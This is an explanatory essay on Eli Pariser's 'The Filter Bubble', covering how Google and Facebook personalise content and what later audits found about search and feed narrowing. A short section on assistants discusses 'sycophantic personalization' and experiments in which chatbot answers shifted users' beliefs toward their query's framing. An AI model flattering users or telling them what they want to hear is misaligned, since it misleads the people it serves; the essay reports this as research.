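# Eli Pariser's "The Filter Bubble" (2011) and its argument about algorithmic personalisation

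## What did Pariser say was new about personalised filtering?

*The Filter Bubble* is a book by Eli Pariser, an American activist who ran the left-leaning campaign group MoveOn.org from 2004 to 2008. He introduced its argument in a TED talk in March 2011, and Penguin Press published the book that May. It is about personalisation, in which software uses data about a person to choose or order what they see. Pariser argued that Google, Facebook and most other large sites had begun to personalise what everyone saw, that few people knew this, and that it would isolate citizens from one another and weaken democracy.

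The book opens with a post on Google's corporate blog, *Personalized Search for Everyone* (2009). Google already personalised results for some account holders, and on 4 December it announced that it would do the same for everybody else, including people who had not signed in. It would use 180 days of search activity linked to an anonymous cookie, a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser. Danny Sullivan, a journalist who covered search engines, explained the effect that same day in Search Engine Land's *Google Now Personalizes Everyone's Search Results*. If someone often clicks on Amazon links, Google ranks Amazon higher in that person's later searches, while a Barnes & Noble customer starts to see more of Barnes & Noble. The boost can lift a page that would have just missed out onto the first page of results, but it will not show Amazon to someone searching for a plumber.

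In *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser describes a larger change, writing that from that morning Google used "fifty-seven signals" to guess who each searcher was and which sites that person would like. He concluded that "there is no standard Google anymore". A signal is a piece of data, such as a click or a location, from which software predicts what a person wants. The book mentions the place of login, the browser and earlier searches. In the Democracy Now! interview *Eli Pariser on "The Filter Bubble"*, he added font size and how long a user hovers over a link. The number fifty-seven became famous, and *You Are What You Search*, a US National Archives blog post, credited it to Google's own announcement. Pariser's endnote, however, cites only an interview with a confidential source.

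### Alone, unseen and unchosen

The filter bubble is Pariser's name for the unique set of information that personalisation creates around each person. In an interview on publication day, The Marginalian's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), he described a "personal universe of information" that combines friends' posts from Facebook, search results from Google and headlines from Yahoo News. Pariser acknowledges in the introduction that people have always preferred media that suit them, but he names three differences between the bubble and a partisan newspaper or channel.

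Pariser argues that each person is alone in their filter bubble. Viewers of a cable channel about a narrow interest, such as golf, have all seen the same programmes and can talk about them, but nobody else receives exactly the mixture that the filters assemble for one user. He therefore calls the bubble a "centrifugal force".

Personalised filtering is also invisible. Viewers of a conservative or liberal news channel generally know which way it leans and can allow for that. Google does not tell searchers what it has inferred about them or what it has moved out of sight, so they can easily mistake tailored results for neutral ones.

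Pariser also said that people don't choose to enter the filter bubble. Someone who turns on Fox News or opens *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, is deciding whose selection to trust, but personalised filters come with the service. He expected them to become harder to avoid because they raise profits. When he listed the differences on the radio, in The Diane Rehm Show's *Eli Pariser*, he left out the point that each person is alone in their bubble and said instead that the bubble is hard to escape.

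Sullivan, however, reported that Google's results page carried a "Web History" link, through which anyone could switch personalisation off, and that a "View customizations" link appeared when Google had altered the results. The change was therefore neither secret nor compulsory. But signed-out users could not inspect the history that Google was using, and Google no longer showed them which earlier query had affected the page. Sullivan also asked what share of searches Google personalised and how much of a typical page changed, but got no figures. "Invisible" is therefore a fair word for the criteria, but less so for the fact of filtering. People could choose to switch personalisation off, but only if they noticed a small link and understood what it was for.

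Solitude is a matter of degree, so it is harder to judge from a description of the system. Two people who share nine results out of ten hardly have separate universes of information. Researchers measured how much people's results overlapped only after the book came out.

### BP and the missing conservatives

Pariser instead offered two stories. In the spring of 2010, while oil from the Deepwater Horizon rig was pouring into the Gulf of Mexico, he asked two friends to search Google for "BP". Both were educated, white, left-leaning women living in the northeastern United States. One saw investment information about the company and the other saw news. One woman's first page included links about the oil spill, while the other's had nothing about it except a promotional advertisement from BP. Google reported about 180 million results to one friend and 139 million to the other. Pariser reasoned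 that if two such similar people got such different pages, the difference between their results and those of an elderly Republican in Texas must be far greater.

In his 2011 interviews, Pariser also described two friends of similar age and politics, both connecting from the New York area, who looked up Egypt during the uprising there. One got results about the protests, and the other got travel sites.

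These are anecdotes. They establish that the pages differed on one occasion, and leave open why. Hannak, Sapieżyński and colleagues, in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013), set out several reasons why identical queries can return different results to people about whom Google has no profile at all:

- Google updates its index of the web constantly, so results change over time.
- Its data centres can return different results for the same query.
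- It adjusts results to the searcher's location, which it reads from the internet address.
- It runs A/B tests, in which it alters some results to see whether users click on them more.
- The previous query can spill over into the next one. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, Google added pages about Urban Outfitters in Hawaii. The effect disappeared after ten minutes.

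Pariser said on The Diane Rehm Show that his friends had searched at the same time, which makes an index update an unlikely cause. The other explanations remain possible. A friend who had just looked up a share price might well have seen investment links for the next few minutes. A ranking boost of the kind Sullivan described moves pages up and down, so it does not obviously explain why the result totals differed by 41 million, but two data centres with different copies of the index might. Pariser reports no comparison like the one Hannak and colleagues used to measure such noise. They ran an identical duplicate of one of their test accounts and treated any difference between the two as the baseline.

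Part of the disagreement is over what counts as personalisation. Location and the previous query are data about the searcher, and Pariser counts both among the signals. Google's *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011), published six months after the book, classes them as "context" and reserves "personalization" mainly for the use of a person's past activity and social connections. Pariser's broader usage seems reasonable, but his argument needs a lasting portrait of an individual, and a difference that fades within ten minutes, or that everyone in the same city shares, doesn't amount to one.

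The other story is about his own Facebook page. Pariser leans left, and he had befriended some conservatives to see what they were reading. Their links never appeared in Top News, the default version of Facebook's feed (the ordered stream of posts that a social network shows a user). He clicked on progressive friends' links more often than conservative friends' links, and on Lady Gaga videos more often than either, and he concluded that the software had been counting these clicks. He writes that Facebook was "apparently" doing this, an important qualifier because he inferred the cause from the absence of the links.

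The conservatives may have posted little. Or their posts may have ranked low because Pariser rarely interacted with them, rather than because of their politics; he had sought them out as new contacts, and users have the least history with new contacts. The links may also still have been available elsewhere on Facebook. Bucher (2012), in *Want to be on the top?*, a study of visibility on the site, describes a second tab, "Most Recent", which most users took for a complete stream of their friends' activity. In February 2011 Facebook changed that tab's default, without notifying anyone, to show only the friends and pages a user interacted with most. This change is better evidence for Pariser's complaint about invisible editing than the anecdote he chose.

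### How clicks become a ranking

Pariser's first chapter explains personalised filtering by starting with an older technique, collaborative filtering, which uses the reactions of many people to predict what one of them will want. He traces it to Tapestry, a 1990 program from Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Tapestry recorded which mass e-mails people opened, answered or deleted, then moved the ones that had engaged readers to the top of the inbox. Amazon used the same idea to sell books from its launch in 1995. Its software records what each customer buys, finds customers whose purchases overlap, and recommends to one what the others have bought. This works without analysing the books themselves, and every sale adds data for future recommendations.

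Google's original ranking method, PageRank, treats a link from one page to another as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that themselves attract many links. This produces the same order for everybody. Google also uses clicks to learn what each person wants. If someone looks up "Larry Page" and chooses the second link over the first, the choice suggests that the second is more relevant to that person. Pariser calls this a click signal. With enough click signals, software can estimate whether someone searching for "panthers" means the animals or the Carolina football team. The clicks are far more useful if Google can connect them to the same person over months. Pariser suspects that this was one purpose of Gmail, which Google launched in 2004 and required people to log in to use.

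Facebook could skip much of the guesswork, because its users listed their friends and interests themselves. Its News Feed at first showed nearly everything that a user's friends did. As friends and posts multiplied the feed became unreadable, and Facebook introduced a ranking formula, EdgeRank. An "edge" is an interaction with an item, such as a comment on a photograph. Pariser names three factors, and Bucher adds that Facebook multiplied them:

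score of an edge = affinity × content weight × recency

Affinity measures how much the user interacts with the person who posted the item, for example by sending messages or visiting their profile. Content weight depends on the type of item or interaction, so a change in relationship status counts for a lot, and a comment probably counts more than a "Like". Recency falls as the item ages.

In an invented example, a close friend with an affinity of 0.9 posted something yesterday. The post has a content weight of 1.0 and its recency has dropped to 0.5, so it scores 0.9 × 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.45. A distant friend with an affinity of 0.3 has just posted an item of the same type, which scores 0.3 × 1.0 × 1.0 = 0.30. The older post ranks higher, and the new one would overtake it only if the older post's recency fell below one third.

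EdgeRank's formula doesn't consider politics, or whether a post matters to anyone but the user. If it did hide posts from Pariser's conservative friends, it did so because he had little contact with them, and it would have hidden their holiday pictures too. Bucher points out that this process is circular, because users can respond only to posts they see, and each response raises their affinity with the person who posted. Pariser uses the term "you loop" for the general pattern in which past clicks decide what a person sees next.

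Facebook was already phasing out the EdgeRank formula when the book appeared. In 2013, Facebook engineers told MarTech for its article *EdgeRank Is Dead* that the company had moved to machine learning about two and a half years earlier. One of them estimated that the new model had as many as 100,000 weights. Affinity, weight and recency still counted, so EdgeRank still illustrates the principle, but it no longer describes how the feed works.

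### Why companies filter

Pariser's explanation is commercial. Google and Facebook make their money from advertising, and they use the data they collect to choose content that keeps people on the site and to help advertisers find likely buyers. When the content is more relevant, people use the site more and produce more data, which improves both the content and the advertisements. The company with the most data wins the advertisers' money if it uses that data well.

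Lock-in helps companies keep collecting data. Pariser uses the term for the point at which leaving a service is so much trouble that users stay even when a rival is better. Someone who left Facebook would have to rebuild their profile, upload their photographs and find their friends again, and those friends would still be on Facebook. Locked-in users also tend to stay logged in, which lets companies follow them on other sites that carry the companies' advertising or tracking cookies. Pariser notes that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, warned as doctoral students that they expected search engines funded by advertising to favour advertisers over users.

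The profit motive is real, but it does not determine how narrow the results will be. Google said it had a reason to hedge, because wrong guesses annoy users. A search for "smx" might mean a marketing conference, an airport in California or a motorcycle club, so Google said it had algorithms designed to show a variety of results. It also said it was not confident enough to infer that someone wanted *The New York Times* and not *The Wall Street Journal*. Google was describing itself and gave no numbers, but its statements show the weak step in Pariser's reasoning, from "Google profits from relevance" to "Google will show people only what they agree with".

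### The Daily Me and its critics

Pariser acknowledges that the idea of a medium tailored to one person predated his book. In *Being Digital* (1995), Nicholas Negroponte, founder of the MIT Media Lab, imagined a software agent that would read every newswire, catch every broadcast and compose a newspaper "in an edition of one", the Daily Me. Negroponte saw this as a cure for information overload. A passage from the book, reproduced by Elon University, also describes a knob, like a volume control, that would let the reader turn personalisation up or down. The filters Pariser describes offered no such adjustment, and at best users could turn them off.

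In the 1990s, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called intelligent agents "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation*. If people saw the world through agents, he argued, advertisers would learn to bribe or hack them. An agent would also work from a "cartoon model" of its user's interests and show that user a cartoon of the world in return. In *My Problem with Agents*, Lanier predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies", which would study how agents work in order to attract them, while ordinary people without that knowledge would become invisible. Pariser thinks events proved Lanier right, and reports that publishers could pay Amazon for promotion disguised as an impartial recommendation. Lanier had no objection to a filter that users could inspect and edit, though he thought it would no longer be an agent.

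The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had already discussed the Daily Me in *Republic.com*, which Pariser dates to 2000 and calls smart and provocative. The new development, according to Pariser, was that the theory had been put into practice. Negroponte's agents had failed as products in the 1990s, when Microsoft's Bob and Apple's Newton sold badly or drew ridicule. Agents then returned without a visible persona, built into sites that people already used, and served the sites' owners as well as the reader.

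Pariser did not want to abolish personalised filters. According to his introduction, people were sending out 900,000 blog posts, 50 million tweets and 210 billion e-mails a day, more than anyone could sort through unaided. Netflix helped its customers find a film among 140,000, and iTunes turned up songs they would otherwise have missed. In interviews he said that he sometimes found restaurant and film recommendations useful, and that he did not mind Amazon suggesting books or, if people knew about it, better-targeted advertisements. He told WNYC Studios, in *The Filter Bubble*, that personalised search is "pretty good if you're searching for pizza". He objected when the same methods invisibly selected the news.

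## Does personalisation isolate people as the book claimed?

Pariser's argument rests on three claims that researchers can test separately: people who use the same service see very different things, software causes the difference, and users do not know about it. The rival explanation is self-selection, in which people narrow what they see through their own choices of friends, sources, queries and clicks. Pariser suggests in the book that a search for "stem cells" might bring "diametrically opposed results" to scientists who support stem cell research and activists who oppose it. He had no measurements for this. Jonathan McPhie, who dealt with search personalisation at Google, told him that it was nearly impossible to guess how the algorithms would affect any one user. A reviewer in Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained that Pariser explored the consequences of his assumptions without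 establishing that they were true.

### Search results overlap more than Pariser expected

Two other reviewers ran their own tests in 2011. Jacob Weisberg, who wrote about the book for Slate, asked five people with different political views to search for "John Boehner", "Barney Frank", "Ryan plan" and "Obamacare" and send him screenshots. The pages differed only slightly, and he saw no political pattern in the differences. Paul Boutin of *The Wall Street Journal* asked a handful of Google users across the country to look up a phrase in the news. According to The Week, they got "almost identical results" and were "kind of disappointed". Other casual tests did find differences, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. All of these tests had the same weakness as Pariser's BP comparison, because a few screenshots are not enough to distinguish personalisation from noise.

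Hannak and colleagues ran a much larger audit (an outside test that compares what a system shows to different real or simulated users) in 2012 and 2013. They paid 200 people in the United States $2 each to run the same 80 Google searches through the researchers' server. With each search, two new accounts with almost no history sent the same query at the same moment. The researchers treated differences between these two accounts as noise, and counted only differences above that level as personalisation. On average, personalisation changed 11.7% of results, or slightly more than one link on a page of ten. An extended version of the paper added 100 Bing users, for whom the figure was 15.8%.

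The top results varied less than those further down. The names of shops such as Gap and Home Depot were among the most personalised queries on Google, although "greece" and "human rights" also made the top ten. Results for questions such as "what is gout" hardly varied. The researchers checked the most personalised pages by hand and found that most of the variation came from location, as people in different places saw different branches of the same shop.

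They then created accounts that differed in one respect at a time, such as age, gender or browser, and gave some of them the searches, clicks and browsing habits of a particular income or ethnic group. The accounts sent 120 queries a day for 30 days. Only being logged in and the location of the IP address made a measurable difference. Past searches and clicks, which drive Pariser's "you loop", had no measurable effect.

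This is strong evidence that the BP story isn't typical, but it has gaps. The invented histories were far shorter than the years of data Google holds on a real person. Google also refused encrypted searches through the researchers' server, so the paid participants used the unencrypted version of the site, where Google switched off some kinds of personalisation. A pilot test found only slight differences between the two versions, but the researchers had wiped the browsers' histories beforehand, which left little to personalise. The researchers describe their figures as a lower bound.

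Salehi and colleagues, who studied academic searches, found a much higher estimate. Lai and Luczak-Roesch (2019) report in *You can't see what you can't see* that only 53% of results in that study appeared in both personalised and unpersonalised searches. But the unpersonalised searches used Startpage, a privacy-focused search site, and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Hiding someone's location changes their results for reasons unrelated to their opinions, so the remaining 47% is a poor measure of a filter bubble.

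None of these tests recorded what people saw when they typed their own queries. Robertson, Green and colleagues did so during the 2018 and 2020 US election campaigns. They reported the results in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), the preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2023. Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved every page of Google results they saw, about 105,000 pages from 276 people in 2018 and 228,000 from 459 in 2020. The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats shared it on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did.

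The average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat saw news sites whose scores differed by 0.062 in 2018 and 0.037 in 2020. The 2020 gap is about as wide as the one between *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*. Even this small gap partly reflects differences in what people searched for, and most of it disappeared when the researchers controlled for query wording and demographic differences such as age. Because they scored whole sites, they could have missed differences between articles from the same newspaper, but they are very unlikely to have missed the parallel universes that Pariser described.

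### What people ask for and click on

The two parties' supporters differed more in the news sites they visited than in the results Google showed them. The gap was 0.106 in 2018 and 0.096 in 2020 for the links they followed from Google, and 0.206 and 0.134 for all the news sites they visited. In both years, the gap for all visits was more than three times the gap for the results Google showed. Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' choices matter more than Google's ranking. Google still showed at least one unreliable news site on 2% of results pages in 2018 and 0.7% in 2020, and Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author, said in Rutgers University's *Are Search Engines Bursting the Filter Bubble?* that the findings do not let such platforms "off the hook".

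Search may even bring people with different political views to the same news sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) compares the political views, on a scale from 0 to 10, of people who reached news sites through Google and people who got there in other ways. The average variance within a site's audience was 3.59 for visits through Google and 2.92 for the rest. This is evidence about sites more than about individuals, because some readers of a site with a mixed audience may visit no other news site.

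People can also narrow their results before they click on anything, by how they word a search. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people stated their beliefs about subjects such as caffeine, crime rates and nuclear energy, then wrote a query to learn more. Depending on the subject, between 9% and 34% of the queries favoured one side, and people tended to favour the side they already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

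The wording of the search had a larger effect on what people concluded. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to google "nuclear energy is good" and others to google "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards the two groups' opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations, a very large effect. For crime rates the difference was 0.29. To test whether the words of the query alone had caused this, the researchers showed another 251 people identical results under different queries about caffeine, and found no difference in belief.

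Few people seem to word their searches this way on purpose. When participants chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, only 8% said they had worded their query to confirm a belief. A search engine with no information about its users can therefore still return results that reflect their assumptions. This happens partly because the software looks for pages that closely match the query, and personalisation plays no part in it.

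### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

Facebook is a better place than a search engine to look for a filter bubble, because people do not type a query to get a feed. In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) followed news stories through the site over six months in 2014 and 2015, using a sample of 10.1 million US users who stated their political views on their profiles. They measured how much of the hard news (politics, national and world affairs) was cross-cutting, meaning it came from the side the reader did not support, and how that share changed at each step.

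| Step | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share if stories came from random users | about 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share among stories that friends posted | 24% | 35% |
| Reduction through Facebook's ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further reduction through the user's clicks | 6% | 17% |

The reductions are relative, so if 24% of the hard news from a liberal's friends is cross-cutting, an 8% reduction leaves roughly 22.5% in the feed. This is a much smaller change than the complete disappearance Pariser noticed on his own page. Liberals lost far more cross-cutting news because of who their friends were than because of the algorithm.

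Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did. This was true for conservatives, but for liberals the ranking removed slightly more than clicking did. The conclusion holds for both groups only if choosing friends counts as choosing news, and the researchers say that Facebook friendships mostly come from school, family and work. Ranking and choice are also harder to separate than the table suggests. The ranking drew on past clicks and interactions, so some of the 8% and 5% reductions attributed to it resulted from earlier choices.

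Later accounts often get these figures wrong. *Science*'s summary of the paper gives reductions of 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, neither of which matches the text. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms* (Koley and Digrajkar, 2025) puts the effect of self-selection at 15–20%, which fits the figure for conservatives but is more than double the one for liberals.

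Critics objected to the sample and to the fact that all three authors worked for Facebook. The Society Pages, a sociology site, pointed out that only 9% of Facebook users stated their politics on their profiles, a figure that appeared only in the supplementary material. Users who state their politics may well have more partisan friends or click more selectively than everyone else, and a sample of ten million does not correct for that. The authors disclosed their employment and said that Facebook had placed no restrictions on the study beyond its data policy and ethics review. They shared code and aggregate data, but outsiders could not draw a different sample of users and repeat the analysis.

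Social Media Collective's *The Facebook “It’s Not Our Fault” Study* (2015) also disputes the emphasis placed on the same numbers. It reads them as showing that the algorithm modestly increases selectivity, and criticises their presentation as a verdict on users. Facebook's own announcement (2015) acknowledged that the feed was slightly more aligned with a person's views than the posts available from friends. Both sides agreed on the direction of the effect, which was small as measured.

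Using data from the 2020 election, Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues compared the political news that 208 million US Facebook users could have seen, the news that appeared in their feeds and the news they engaged with. Their study, published in *Science* in 2023, found that liberal and conservative audiences grew further apart at each step, which suggests that ranking added to segregation. Solomon Messing, who co-wrote the 2015 study, disputes this in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. He argues that the result depends on classifying whole websites, which greatly overstates the influence of ranking. A newspaper can publish some articles that liberals share and others that conservatives share, and a single score for the newspaper hides that difference. Messing has an earlier finding to defend, but his objection is serious and leaves the size of Facebook's contribution unsettled.

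### Short-video feeds

Friends matter much less on TikTok, where the For You page draws on videos from across the platform. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) tested the page with 68 simulated US accounts. Each account first searched for and watched videos about an assigned subject, usually from one side of the argument. It then scrolled the For You page for about an hour a day, for 9 or 15 days. A language model decided which videos fitted the account's interests. The account watched those in full, liked and bookmarked them, and skipped the rest after a second or two.

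Most accounts also watched any cooking videos that came up, so the researchers could compare a contested subject with a harmless one. The results depended heavily on the subject. Among the accounts that had started with a contested subject alone, the eight assigned to US politics saw 5,117 political videos. The eight assigned to flat-earth beliefs saw 735 videos on that subject, while those assigned to vaccination saw 126 and those assigned to climate change saw only 6. Cooking videos gradually took over these feeds. Cooking's popularity does not fully explain this, because vaccination is also a very popular subject on TikTok.

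The politics accounts come closest to what Pariser predicted. Accounts that started on one side saw mostly that side, and only occasionally the other, for all fifteen days, but their feeds did not become more one-sided over time. The simulated users were also more single-minded than most people, since they liked everything they agreed with and skipped everything else. Another four accounts watched both sides equally but still got mostly left-leaning videos, so TikTok was not reflecting a preference. The researchers suggest that current events and the popularity of such videos may be responsible.

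In *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrowing in the range of subjects shown to users, rather than in the range of political views. They trained two software agents to imitate the viewing habits of two real people, then ran them on new accounts at Bilibili, a Chinese video site. After 800 interactions, the number of different categories in a run of 50 videos had fallen by 20% for one agent and 40% for the other.

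The researchers also tested how easily a user could get out of a filter bubble. Once an account had adapted to an agent, they reversed the agent's habits, so that it lingered on what it had previously skipped. They scored the resulting change in the mix of categories from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the scores ranged from 0.11 on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to 0.34 on Bilibili. Past behaviour evidently continues to influence a feed, as in Pariser's "you loop", but the study imitated only two users, too few to establish how strong that influence usually is.

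### Do people know?

Early research supported Pariser's claim that many users are unaware of personalisation. In *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know the site filtered their feed. When the researchers showed participants the posts Facebook had left out, many were surprised or angry. Some had thought friends were deliberately hiding posts from them. The sample was too small to reliably estimate how many Facebook users were unaware of the filtering, but the mistake about friends illustrates the harm that invisible filtering can do.

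More recent users seem to notice that their feeds are selected for them. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 daily users of Xiaohongshu and Douyin, aged 21 to 32. All of them had noticed their feeds becoming repetitive, and one said that the algorithm knew only "one side of me". The sample was small, and these young, heavy users are probably more aware of personalisation than most.

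People can know that a feed is personalised without knowing what is in it, how it selects posts, or how to change it. In the same study, participants browsed a test feed that the researchers had filled with posts from two or three categories. When the software showed them the breakdown, one participant had not realised that the feed was "that skewed". Three of the 12 had tried marking posts as "not interested" in their normal feeds, and one of these complained of getting more posts from the same category.

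### Variety of subjects and political isolation

Xie and Qi, who have Xiaohongshu e-mail addresses, write that Pariser's thesis "has held up well empirically". Axel Bruns, a media scholar at Queensland University of Technology, rejects it. In a 2019 article in *Internet Policy Review*, he argued that the filter bubble never had a clear, testable definition, and that people's existing political convictions may explain much of what others blame on algorithms.

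Bruns and the computer scientists who work on recommendations are mostly talking about different things. The computer scientists tend to measure the variety of subjects in a feed, so one that shows only food and skincare counts as narrow. Bruns is concerned with whether people stop encountering opposing political views. A feed can become narrower without becoming more partisan, as happened in the TikTok audit when cooking videos crowded out vaccination and climate change.

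Pariser's argument includes both kinds of narrowing, but his claim that citizens live in "parallel but separate universes" depends on the political kind, which exists but is more common on television than online. *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* (Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2022) analysed billions of browsing and viewing events from 2016 to 2019. It estimated that 17% of Americans were in partisan-segregated audiences through television, which did not use personalised filters, compared with about 4% online.

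### Assistants that answer directly

Pariser asked Nicholas Negroponte, who had imagined the Daily Me, what would happen to news that is important but unpopular. As Farnam Street recounts, Negroponte described a range from "sycophantic personalization", in which software praises its users and gives them exactly what they want to hear, to a parental approach, in which it gives them what they need to know whether they like it or not. His description applies more directly to a chatbot than to a list of links, because a chatbot composes the answer itself.

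Leung and Urminsky repeated part of their search experiment with answers from ChatGPT, using the older GPT-3.5 model. They showed 774 people its answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers included the other side, but people's beliefs still moved in the direction of the query. The two groups ended up about half a standard deviation apart on nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime. The effect did not require any personal information about them. An assistant that remembers months of conversation has far more information about its user, but this experiment did not test one.

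In another experiment, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental ability. The researchers had instructed one version to give the most relevant answer and another to give a balanced one, and both were limited to about 250 words. People who got the balanced answer viewed ageing more positively afterwards, with an average score of 3.98 against 3.40 for the other group. They also rated their answer no less useful or relevant than the other group rated theirs, so in this case the chatbot did not need to give a narrow answer to satisfy its users.

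## What harm did Pariser expect, and has it appeared?

In *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser predicted that people would learn less because they met fewer surprises, that their past clicks would limit who they became, and that citizens would lose the shared public debate a democracy needs. Measuring what people see cannot settle how it affects them, because a narrow feed may be harmless and a varied one can still do damage.

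### Fewer surprises

Chapter 3 starts from confirmation bias, people's tendency to notice and believe what fits their existing views. Such information is also more pleasant to read, so people click on it more, and filters that learn from clicks supply more of it. Pariser illustrates the bias with a rough football game between Princeton and Dartmouth in 1951. Psychologists showed a film of the game to students from both colleges and asked them to count the fouls. Princeton students counted an average of 9.8 by Dartmouth, while Dartmouth students counted 4.3. The bias is real, but showing both groups the same film did not remove it.

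Pariser also argues that filters screen out the confusing events that make people want to learn. He relies on an experiment by Proulx and Heine, reported in *Connections From Kafka*. They gave each of 40 psychology students one of two illustrated stories about a country dentist, either a conventional story or an adaptation of Franz Kafka that broke down into non sequiturs. The students then copied out 45 strings of letters, unaware that the order of the letters followed a hidden rule. Finally, they were shown a new list of 60 strings and tried to pick out the 30 that followed the same rule.

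The Kafka readers scored an average of 12.2 and the others 7.5, where the score was the number of right choices minus wrong ones. The Kafka readers found about 17 of the 30 strings and the others found 12, while both groups made between four and five wrong choices. Pariser describes the strings as numbers and says that the Kafka group did "nearly twice as well", but their average score was 63% higher. A second study, in which 53 students argued either that they had two separate selves or that they had one, produced a similar gap.

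This is weak support for a claim about the web. Neither study involved news or a filter, and a story that makes no sense is very different from an article by a political opponent. The students also learned the rule without trying to, and Proulx and Heine left open whether the effect extends to deliberate study. Their review of earlier research raises a bigger problem for Pariser. Hundreds of studies had found that people reaffirm their existing beliefs when their sense of meaning is threatened, so unsettling content might strengthen the bias he wants it to counter.

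Pariser's point about unknown gaps is more persuasive. Newspaper readers who skip the foreign pages still notice a flood in Pakistan, so they know roughly what they are ignoring. A personalised feed doesn't show its users what it has left out. Pariser concludes that filters turn known gaps in people's knowledge into unknown ones, and that people can't be curious about something they don't realise is missing. But media without personalisation also leave unknown gaps. A chronological feed, which orders posts by time, doesn't show users what they have failed to follow, and a newspaper doesn't list the stories its editors rejected.

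There is also evidence that search engines and social media bring people news they would otherwise miss. In surveys published in 2018, the media researchers Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen found that people who used search engines to find news used more news sources than those who didn't. So did people who came across news on social media while there for other reasons. The surveys relied on what people remembered, and people who use more sources may still read little that surprises them. But if these services usually narrowed people's range of news, we would expect their users to have fewer sources.

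### The you loop

In Chapter 4, on identity, Pariser illustrates the "you loop" with a Facebook user who looks up an old college girlfriend, Sally, out of mild curiosity. The software treats the visit as a sign of interest and puts more of Sally's posts in his feed. Still mildly curious, he clicks on the photographs of her children and pets, and those clicks raise her ranking again. For months he sees more of Sally than of people who matter far more to him.

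Pariser calls Sally a "local maximum", a term he takes from Matt Cohler, an early Facebook employee. Cohler's example is a blind hiker in the Sierra Nevada who is told always to walk uphill. The hiker will probably end up on top of a foothill, where every step leads down. Software that makes small adjustments to win more clicks can get stuck in the same way. Showing slightly less of Sally loses clicks, so the software never tries the very different feed that the user would have liked better.

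Pariser's larger claim is that personalisation changes the person as well as the feed. He argues that repeated exposure makes a subject seem more important, and that people infer their tastes from their own behaviour. Someone who has clicked on several articles about Ozzy Osbourne may decide they are a fan and click on more. As evidence for the effect of exposure, Pariser cites a 1982 experiment in which the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed people doctored television news for six days. Among viewers who saw extra stories about pollution, pollution rose from fifth to second in a ranking of six national problems.

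However, Iyengar chose those stories, and the viewers' clicks played no part. His experiment supports one half of the loop, in which media change people, but doesn't show that the whole cycle narrows anyone. Audits with simulated users can't show that either, because a simulated user has fixed tastes. The politics accounts in the TikTok audit did not become more one-sided, which is evidence about the software but not about how fifteen days of such videos would affect a person.

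As a remedy, Pariser proposes that the software test its guesses. If someone enjoys a romantic comedy, Netflix will suggest another and start to classify that person as a fan of the genre. He argues that it should also suggest *Blade Runner*, a bleak science-fiction film, to check whether the classification is wrong. This would help with local maxima, but most fans of romantic comedies will skip *Blade Runner*, and a site that depends on users' attention loses a little of it with every failed test.

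Correctly predicting what someone will click on may still be a poor guide to what that person wants. Researchers who studied film rentals found that people put worthy films such as *Schindler's List* in their Netflix queues and left them there while they watched lighter ones. Economists call this present bias, a preference for what is enjoyable now over what one would choose for one's future self. Pariser points out that clicks reflect only what people want in the moment. What people share on Facebook shows more of their aspirations, but sharing is also partly a performance for friends, and he admits to sharing long articles he had barely read.

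The last danger in the chapter is persuasion profiling, or learning what kinds of argument work on a particular person. Dean Eckles, a Stanford doctoral student who advised Facebook, noticed that some shoppers trust experts while others want a bargain or the most popular product. He found that he could make marketing 30 to 40% more effective just by leaving out the approaches that put a person off. Such a profile is valuable because it carries over from one product to another. Pariser feared that politicians would use these profiles to target each voter's fears and weak moments. Persuasion profiling also works best in secret. For example, an automated coach's praise loses its effect if the user learns that the coach gives it because they respond well to praise.

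Persuasion profiling does not require a filter bubble, since a campaign could use it on someone who gets news from many sources. Eckles's figures come from marketing, and Pariser offers no test of whether a style of argument that helps sell cameras also changes votes.

### The loss of a common argument

Facebook's engineers named their button Like, and Pariser thinks the choice had political consequences. People readily press it when a friend finishes a marathon, but not under the headline "Darfur sees bloodiest month in two years". If what spreads depends on likes, he argues, homelessness, prisons and other slow, unpleasant subjects will drop out of view. Eckles called this the "friendly world syndrome", in contrast to the "mean world" that George Gerbner, a communications researcher, found heavy television viewers believed they lived in. Newspaper editors, by contrast, had kept the war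 in Afghanistan on the front page although few people wanted to read about it. Pariser himself found the subject a chore, but says he kept reading because the editors kept printing it.

In Chapter 5, Pariser applies the argument to elections by imagining how the 2016 presidential race might look to someone who always votes for the same party and prefers to read about soccer and robots. The other party considers this voter a lost cause and their own party takes the vote for granted, so neither advertises to them. Their feed contains no politics, and they may hardly notice the campaign. A swing voter gets many messages about whichever issue seems most likely to persuade them.

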